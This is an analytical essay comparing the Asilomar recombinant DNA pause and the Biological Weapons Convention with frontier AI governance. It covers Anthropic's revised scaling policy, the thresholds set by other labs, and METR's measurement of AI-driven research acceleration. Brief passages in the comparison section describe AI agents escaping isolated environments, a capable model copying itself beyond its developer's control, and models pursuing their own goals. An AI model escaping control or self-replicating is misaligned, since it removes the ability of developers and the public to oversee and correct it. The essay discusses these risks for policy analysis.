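The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* might pass the new genes to other bacteria and spread them among people, animals or plants. They asked only for caution in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975.

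### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), who headed NIH when it issued its guidelines, writes in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that about 90 of those invited were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now thought everyone should get on with their experiments. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) thinks the majority accepted rules partly because they feared harsher ones from the federal government, as he writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

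The conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
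| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be much more harmful or to resist treatment | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

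The weakened bacteria mattered most. Scientists could breed strains that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, so an escape would do little harm even if the physical barriers failed. Participants expected such strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and they promised to share them freely. Some experiments still had to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. Participants treated all these assignments as provisional and expected to loosen or tighten them as evidence came in.

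NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its press release, NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar rules and said they would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, some 25,000 in all. Its director also planned to ask journal editors to have researchers describe the containment they used. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. The US Commerce Department confirmed in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that they had no legal effect on private research. Proposals in Congress to extend them to industry did not become law, but many companies followed them voluntarily.

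NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978. Biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, which made it less likely that a stray animal gene would work in a bacterium. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. They also conceded that the scientists who had seen no risk in 1975 now appeared to have been right.

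### Why the pause held

Berg and Singer write that scientists observed the pause universally, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* makes the same claim. However, nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim rests on the absence of known violations, and Berg had led the effort to pause the research.

Few people had to agree, and they mostly knew one another. Cohen and Boyer, whose laboratories were important sources of plasmids and enzymes for other researchers, had both signed. Most of the laboratories also depended on public money. No rule tied grants to compliance during the pause, but a scientist who openly defied the National Academy had reason to worry about their next grant application. After 1976, the NIH made following the guidelines a condition of funding.

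Scientists would have gained little by breaking the pause in secret. Fredrickson explains that a scientist earned credit by publishing a discovery in enough detail for others to confirm it. Anyone who ran a deferred experiment would have had to either publish and admit the breach, or keep quiet and risk someone else getting credit for the discovery. This gave the pause some of the visibility that makes cooperation possible in repeated games, even without inspectors.

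The pause was also narrow and temporary. It covered two types of experiment, and the conference that reviewed it ended only seven months after the letter. Scientists who wanted to resume knew they would have to wait until the hazards had been assessed or there were better ways to contain them. An open-ended ban would have given impatient laboratories more reason to break it.

The pause is weaker evidence that controls prevent harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, cites Asilomar as evidence that high-risk research can proceed safely under careful controls, and points to decades of work without a documented public health incident. But if the experiments were harmless, they would have caused no incidents without the controls either. Their harmlessness also made it easy to lift the restrictions. If the early tests had shown a real danger, scientists would have had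 to hold back for years while the commercial value of the work rose.

### Commerce under the guidelines

That value was already rising during the pause. In May 1974 *The New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day manufacture insulin. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, three months before Asilomar. Berg learned of the application shortly before the conference, but most participants did not know about it. Cobb thinks that if the public had known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. In April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out, Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

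Compliance then became less reliable. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher had mistaken approval for certification, but that the team kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and only later destroyed them. An observer who studied Boyer's laboratory at the time found that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

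Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory of the highest containment level, so Genentech's Boyer lawfully avoided the restrictions by commissioning chemists to build an artificial gene, which they did not cover. The company announced bacterial insulin in 1978. Avoiding the restrictions also avoided the hazard, because they existed to contain unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and a synthetic gene had none. The same might not be true of a limit on AI. If a rule applied only above a certain amount of computing power, a developer could stay below that threshold by using better algorithms and still build the system that the rule was meant to prevent.

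### What Asilomar left out

Historians have criticised the conference for who set its agenda and what they left out. Berg drew up the final invitation list. The biologist Ethan Signer belonged to a group that wanted the public to have a say in who bore the risks and who received the benefits. He proposed discussing eugenics and control over the direction of research. The organisers did not invite him. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussing military uses of gene splicing and the genetic engineering of humans.

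Susan Wright, a historian of the period, goes further and calls Asilomar an "inherently political event" that supported an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls. Her email is quoted in *spineless again*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, an advocacy group to which she belongs. She says the plan could work only if the organisers kept military, industrial and medical applications out of the discussion. Berg and Singer reply that they narrowed the agenda deliberately because time was short and the applications were still speculative, while the possible danger to public health was urgent.

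Their defence is reasonable for human genetic engineering, because that was a distant prospect in 1975. It is weaker for commerce, because a patent application was already on file, and weakest for weapons. Berg later admitted, "We didn't discuss biological warfare." Baltimore explained that the scientists had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was keeping to a treaty against it. Both remarks appear in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026). According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret weapons programme.

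### The Biological Weapons Convention

Baltimore had in mind the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It closed a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons but let states develop and stockpile them. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists that gap as one reason many countries kept offensive programmes.

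Members of the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also may not make weapons or equipment to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The ban depends on what the agents are for, not on a list of organisms. This keeps it up to date as biology changes, but it makes violations hard to prove. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and the same equipment can grow them for a weapon.

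The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say the convention lacks verification partly because a biological weapons programme is harder to identify than, for example, a nuclear one.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics, a danger that the Berg letter was meant to avoid.

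In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. Outsiders knew the laboratory existed but could not establish what its staff were doing. In Statecraft's *how to catch a lab leak*, the biologist Matthew Meselson recalls that German intelligence had known of it during the Second World War. Meselson and his team gained access to the city only in 1992. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that an airborne release would explain.

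In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down before any outsider saw Russia's military laboratories.

Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the measures would not catch determined cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations ended without an agreement, and the convention still has no inspection system.

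Imperiale and Casadevall nevertheless count the convention as a success. It has 188 member states, and they know of no documented biological attack by one state on another since it took effect. It is uncertain how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and nuclear weapons gave the major powers another way to deter attack. The convention may have strengthened the taboo on use, but it did not prevent a determined member from building an arsenal.

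### How AI development compares

Neither limit required most participants to give up a large gain. A laboratory that joined the 1974 pause delayed some of its experiments by a few months. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and because it had nuclear weapons, it could keep to the ban even when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. AI companies and governments expect to gain far more from getting ahead. If a rival could turn a secret lead in AI research into a decisive advantage, as Chan and colleagues fear, a government that suspected cheating would find it much harder to keep complying. In this respect AI development is closer to the insulin race, in which laboratories began cutting corners once working faster gave them an advantage.

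Violations would also be harder to see than in 1974. A molecular biologist had to publish to benefit from an experiment, whereas an AI company can profit from a model it uses only internally. The Sverdlovsk laboratory is a closer parallel. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but knowing where they are is not enough to tell whether the chips inside are serving customers, testing safety measures or training a successor model. Biological weapons inspectors would face the same difficulty with equipment that has both peaceful and military uses. Records of computation might make AI easier to check, though companies would worry about trade secrets, a concern that helped to defeat the protocol in 2001.

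Frontier AI resembles early gene splicing in that it has few leading developers, and many of their staff know one another. But the biologists at Asilomar came mainly from the United States and its allies, with a small Soviet delegation and, according to Cobb, nobody from China. A limit on AI that excluded China would leave out a leading competitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt would need global enforcement, since anyone who built superintelligence would endanger everyone.

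All three activities are easy to resume. Frozen bacteria stay viable, a state that destroys its stockpile can grow another, and a developer can restart training from a saved copy of a model. This makes a temporary limit easier to accept, but it also lets a party that cheats advance quickly. The harm they cause may be much harder to reverse. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers of Asilomar, warned before the meeting that accidents with altered organisms would be self-replicating, and a capable AI model that escaped its developer's control could also copy itself.

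The biologists could test their fears gradually, starting with weakened bacteria and relaxing the rules as results came in. Even so, the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, wondered how anyone could establish the real hazards without taking some risk. AI researchers can run small experiments in isolated environments, but the main danger of recursive self-improvement might appear only in systems capable enough to escape those environments, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

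Cobb argues that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and he cites AI as a case where regulators acted too late. The history of gene splicing partly supports him, because the pause came before a biotechnology industry existed and NIH never gained authority over private companies. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder can impose safety rules through research grants as NIH did. The nearest precedent for controlling private developers may be a promise Cohen made in 1976, when colleagues challenged him about the patent. He said Stanford would require companies using the technique to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this worked, but a supplier of chips or computing power could attach similar conditions to its contracts with AI developers.

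## Company thresholds: Anthropic's promise to pause and what became of it

Frontier AI companies wrote the first limits on their work themselves. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The policies share a basic design. The company sets thresholds, which describe capabilities that would make a model dangerous, and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, the company must have a matching safeguard in place, and it promises to stop if the safeguard is not ready.

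For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Without the promise to stop, Anthropic could keep training stronger models while still building these safeguards.

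### The original promise

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's earlier commitment as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes it as a commitment to pause.

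The commitment was still voluntary. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy. The policy's text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The same writer concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. One reader replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

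Anthropic also checked its own compliance and disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but the change also showed that Anthropic could rewrite a rule soon after breaking it.

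The policy originally had no separate threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with a lower level for automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. On 10 February 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that level would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks after the February decision.

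### Version 3.0 and its conditions about competitors

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February and dropped the unconditional promise. In a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

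In the policy itself, Anthropic relies on the case for a careful leader. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had been tested.

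Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Two further commitments cover competitors that take strong precautions.

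| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
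| None of these | No delay |

The last row follows from the others. It covers the case that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind, and the case in which Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. If so, clear evidence that nobody will catch up soon would be hard to find. Anthropic used to need adequate safeguards before it could continue, but under the new policy it has to stop only if it has evidence about other companies.

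Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its policy has stated this explicitly since April 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether precautions are adequate. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers create the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. These requirements are a check on hasty decisions, but everyone who makes the decision is part of Anthropic's own governance.

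Critics objected mainly to the loss of trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* focused more on competition and noted that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone.

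The defence and the criticism can both be right. A lone pause may achieve little, as Gan's model also suggests, but withdrawing the promise may still have made coordination harder. Rivals have less reason to trust a company's next promise if it withdrew the last one as competition intensified.

### The current threshold for AI research

Anthropic now treats its threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

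- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the usual rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

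Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so meeting the threshold would take an 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because progress may not rise in proportion to effort.

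Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 to exclude a situation that might otherwise have counted. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its former rate because new ideas had become harder to find, but AI restored the old rate. AI would have doubled progress compared with no AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion fits the aim of detecting the start of a runaway process, but it also means that a company could come to rely on AI for half of its progress, with people understanding less and less of the work, and never reach the threshold.

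The words "or expect" also matter, because they let a forecast trigger the threshold. A threshold that required observed results would take effect late, since benchmarks measure progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see the evidence for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic later told investors, on 10 November 2026, that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

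Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to do the following:

- carry out ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their inner workings
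- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme together
- publish its findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had achieved the fourth aim on 6 October for its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The policy also contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry. For example, developers should be able to show that neither attackers backed by leading states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

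It is less clear whether the November determination activates the promises about competitors, which apply to a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will imminently have. According to Zinner, the company had concluded a day earlier, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and it did not identify the future models it had in mind. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was also considering changing the policy to keep people in control of frontier development, because it did not expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

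### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it.

| Company and level | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the rate of progress | Records, assessments, security research and outside review, with a delay only in some circumstances |
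| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model can do AI research fully automatically, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
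| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Still stronger security and the same review |

OpenAI's upper threshold is a fivefold acceleration, and reaching it triggers a halt. Anthropic's is a doubling, which takes effect much earlier but requires less of the company. An early threshold gives people time to prepare, while a late one with a halt offers more protection only if the company recognises that it has reached the threshold and follows its own rule. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially", which leaves the most room for interpretation.

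Each company also makes the decision itself. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and supervision by a board committee. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. OpenAI, like Anthropic, could lower its standards in response to a careless rival. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

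### The call for a joint slowdown

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In June, it called for a coordinated and verifiable option to slow AI development in *When AI builds itself*. In September, Amodei went further and wrote that the industry must improve AI models more slowly.

Anthropic can consistently ask for a joint limit while refusing to stop alone if it thinks it is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in either should do both. The two positions would conflict only if Anthropic thought the danger was so great that it should stop whatever others did.

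A company that wants a joint slowdown could also help bring one about by promising in advance to stop if its main rivals did. This promise would not require it to stop unless they agreed to. Anthropic comes close to this in its current policy, but it promises only to match rivals' precautions, not to match a pause, and it first requires strong evidence that the others have contained the risk. If every company adopted the same clause, each would be waiting for the others to go first, much as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model prefer to stop second.

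Anthropic has done more to let outsiders check its work, which is another way to build trust. It gave METR access to staff and unpublished data, and in September it committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company. But it removed much of the detail from METR's published findings. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. Both concerns are legitimate, and any scheme for verifying a joint slowdown would have to address them.

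Critics point to what Anthropic was doing at the same time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. The list includes the withdrawal of the promise, compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. Calvin also cites the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The decisions show that Anthropic will give up revenue for some of its aims, but they are weaker evidence that it would give up its position in the race, since export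 controls and a ban on sales to Chinese companies also hold back competitors.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic has slowed some of its work without waiting for others. In the summer of 2026 it paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. The pause lasted several weeks, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of its training that year.

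A larger delay followed in November, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, because it had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet first. Amodei described this as a precaution and denied that any incident had prompted it. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

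The delay could grow if the work is not going well by January, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic had also postponed some product launches and held back one advanced model from full internal deployment while it tested the model further. It planned to try a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones.

Six weeks is a substantial delay when rivals are a few months behind, and it undermines the idea that a company can never slow down unless its rivals do. But research continued on a smaller scale, and the model that starts training in January can use any better methods that staff and AI systems find in the meantime. The delay to pretraining therefore sets the next model back by less than six weeks. Moving researchers to safety work probably slows the improvement loop more, because it reduces the effort going into capabilities.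 Anthropic set the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, and it can change both.

### Money and control

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep going. In May 2026 it announced a valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it confidentially submitted draft documents for a public share sale (Anthropic, 2026). The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* emphasizes that the warning about AI development came only afterwards. This order proves little about motive, since a share sale takes months to prepare, but it does show that Anthropic was asking for an option to slow down while preparing to raise money for faster development.

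On 10 November Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78 each, which would value it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year. It also had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion, or about $1.4 billion a week, would fall due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers while a training run is paused, but a long pause would make it harder to earn the revenue it needs to make these payments.

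Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the company's share prospectus, that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, and that apart from the evaluators it would pace its work only if the rest of the industry did too. The November delay shows that Anthropic will make some exceptions.

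Outside shareholders will have limited power to make Anthropic speed up or slow down, because a special share gives its seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Mint, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). That protects the founders if they choose safety over profit, but each also planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering and would keep a large stake in the company's success.

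Anthropic's shares rose 8% to $99 on the day it announced the first delay, soon after the listing, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece. A single day's price can reflect other news, and the response to a six-week delay that the company controls is weak evidence of how investors would react to an open-ended one.

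## METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. METR published a measurement of that speed on 5 November 2026, after working with the company's internal data for 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The evidence for the increase is better than the evidence that AI caused most of it.

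### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic invited METR to do the study, according to an Associated Press story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models. It would lose no fee by criticising a company, but it still depends on companies for continued access.

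METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces the summary of what METR had access to, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them
- historical data on training compute and on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms
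- headcount, and which staff members had contributed to which advances
- the volume of code and the cost of running AI agents
- staff surveys, documents about research that AI did on its own, and about 15 interviews

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data for the same reason. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR considered them the best-informed people at the company on measuring acceleration, and it probably needed their help to interpret the data, but their involvement makes the study less independent of Anthropic's own estimates.

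METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

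### How METR arrived at a factor of two

Single benchmarks are poor at tracking progress over years because models eventually get nearly everything right. Anthropic therefore uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method, which comes from exam design, places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty, so two models' scores can be compared even if they took different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

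To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the slope was 15.5 points a year before a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86.

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty in the fit but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Taking the other evidence into account, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the METR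 staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

METR's result depends partly on unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with that model, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included these newer models. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Regulators or rivals without access to internal models could therefore miss an acceleration until months after it began. However, the slope since October 2025 is based on one year of models, so a few recent scores can change it considerably.

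The choice of tests can also affect the scores. Anthropic used 11 evaluations to place Claude Opus 4.8 on its index, compared with 25 for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that all the values on the new chart had shifted slightly. The shift is reassuringly small, but a score based on fewer tests is generally noisier.

### What it means to attribute 80% to AI

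Several news reports also repeated METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, though Infobae adds that METR considers this figure very uncertain. The estimate does not mean that AI does 80% of Anthropic's research or accounts for 80% of the progress.

If the earlier rate of progress was 1 and the present rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at a rate of 1.2. AI would therefore be responsible for 40% of current progress (0.8 out of 2) and would make the company about 1.67 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2).

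A factor of 1.67 is below Anthropic's threshold, which requires a rate at least double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes rates above and below that, so Anthropic may or may not have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed it already. One possible argument for her conclusion is that Anthropic's staff already used AI for some of their work during the baseline period, so the rate without significant help would be below 1.2 and the factor above 1.67.

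### Other possible causes

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so METR had to infer it. Its researchers had thought a marked acceleration unlikely without a dramatic increase in some other input, because new ideas get harder to find and much of the progress comes from growing computing power. The use of AI had increased dramatically, and staff told METR that it was making them much faster. It is reasonable to infer that AI caused the acceleration, and METR's initial scepticism adds some weight to that inference. But METR reached it by elimination, so it could be wrong if there was a cause METR didn't consider, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) emphasises that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI as the cause.

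Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was still growing steadily, but that growth contributes to both slopes and so cannot explain the difference between them. Companies also need chips for experiments, and they have had more money to buy them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

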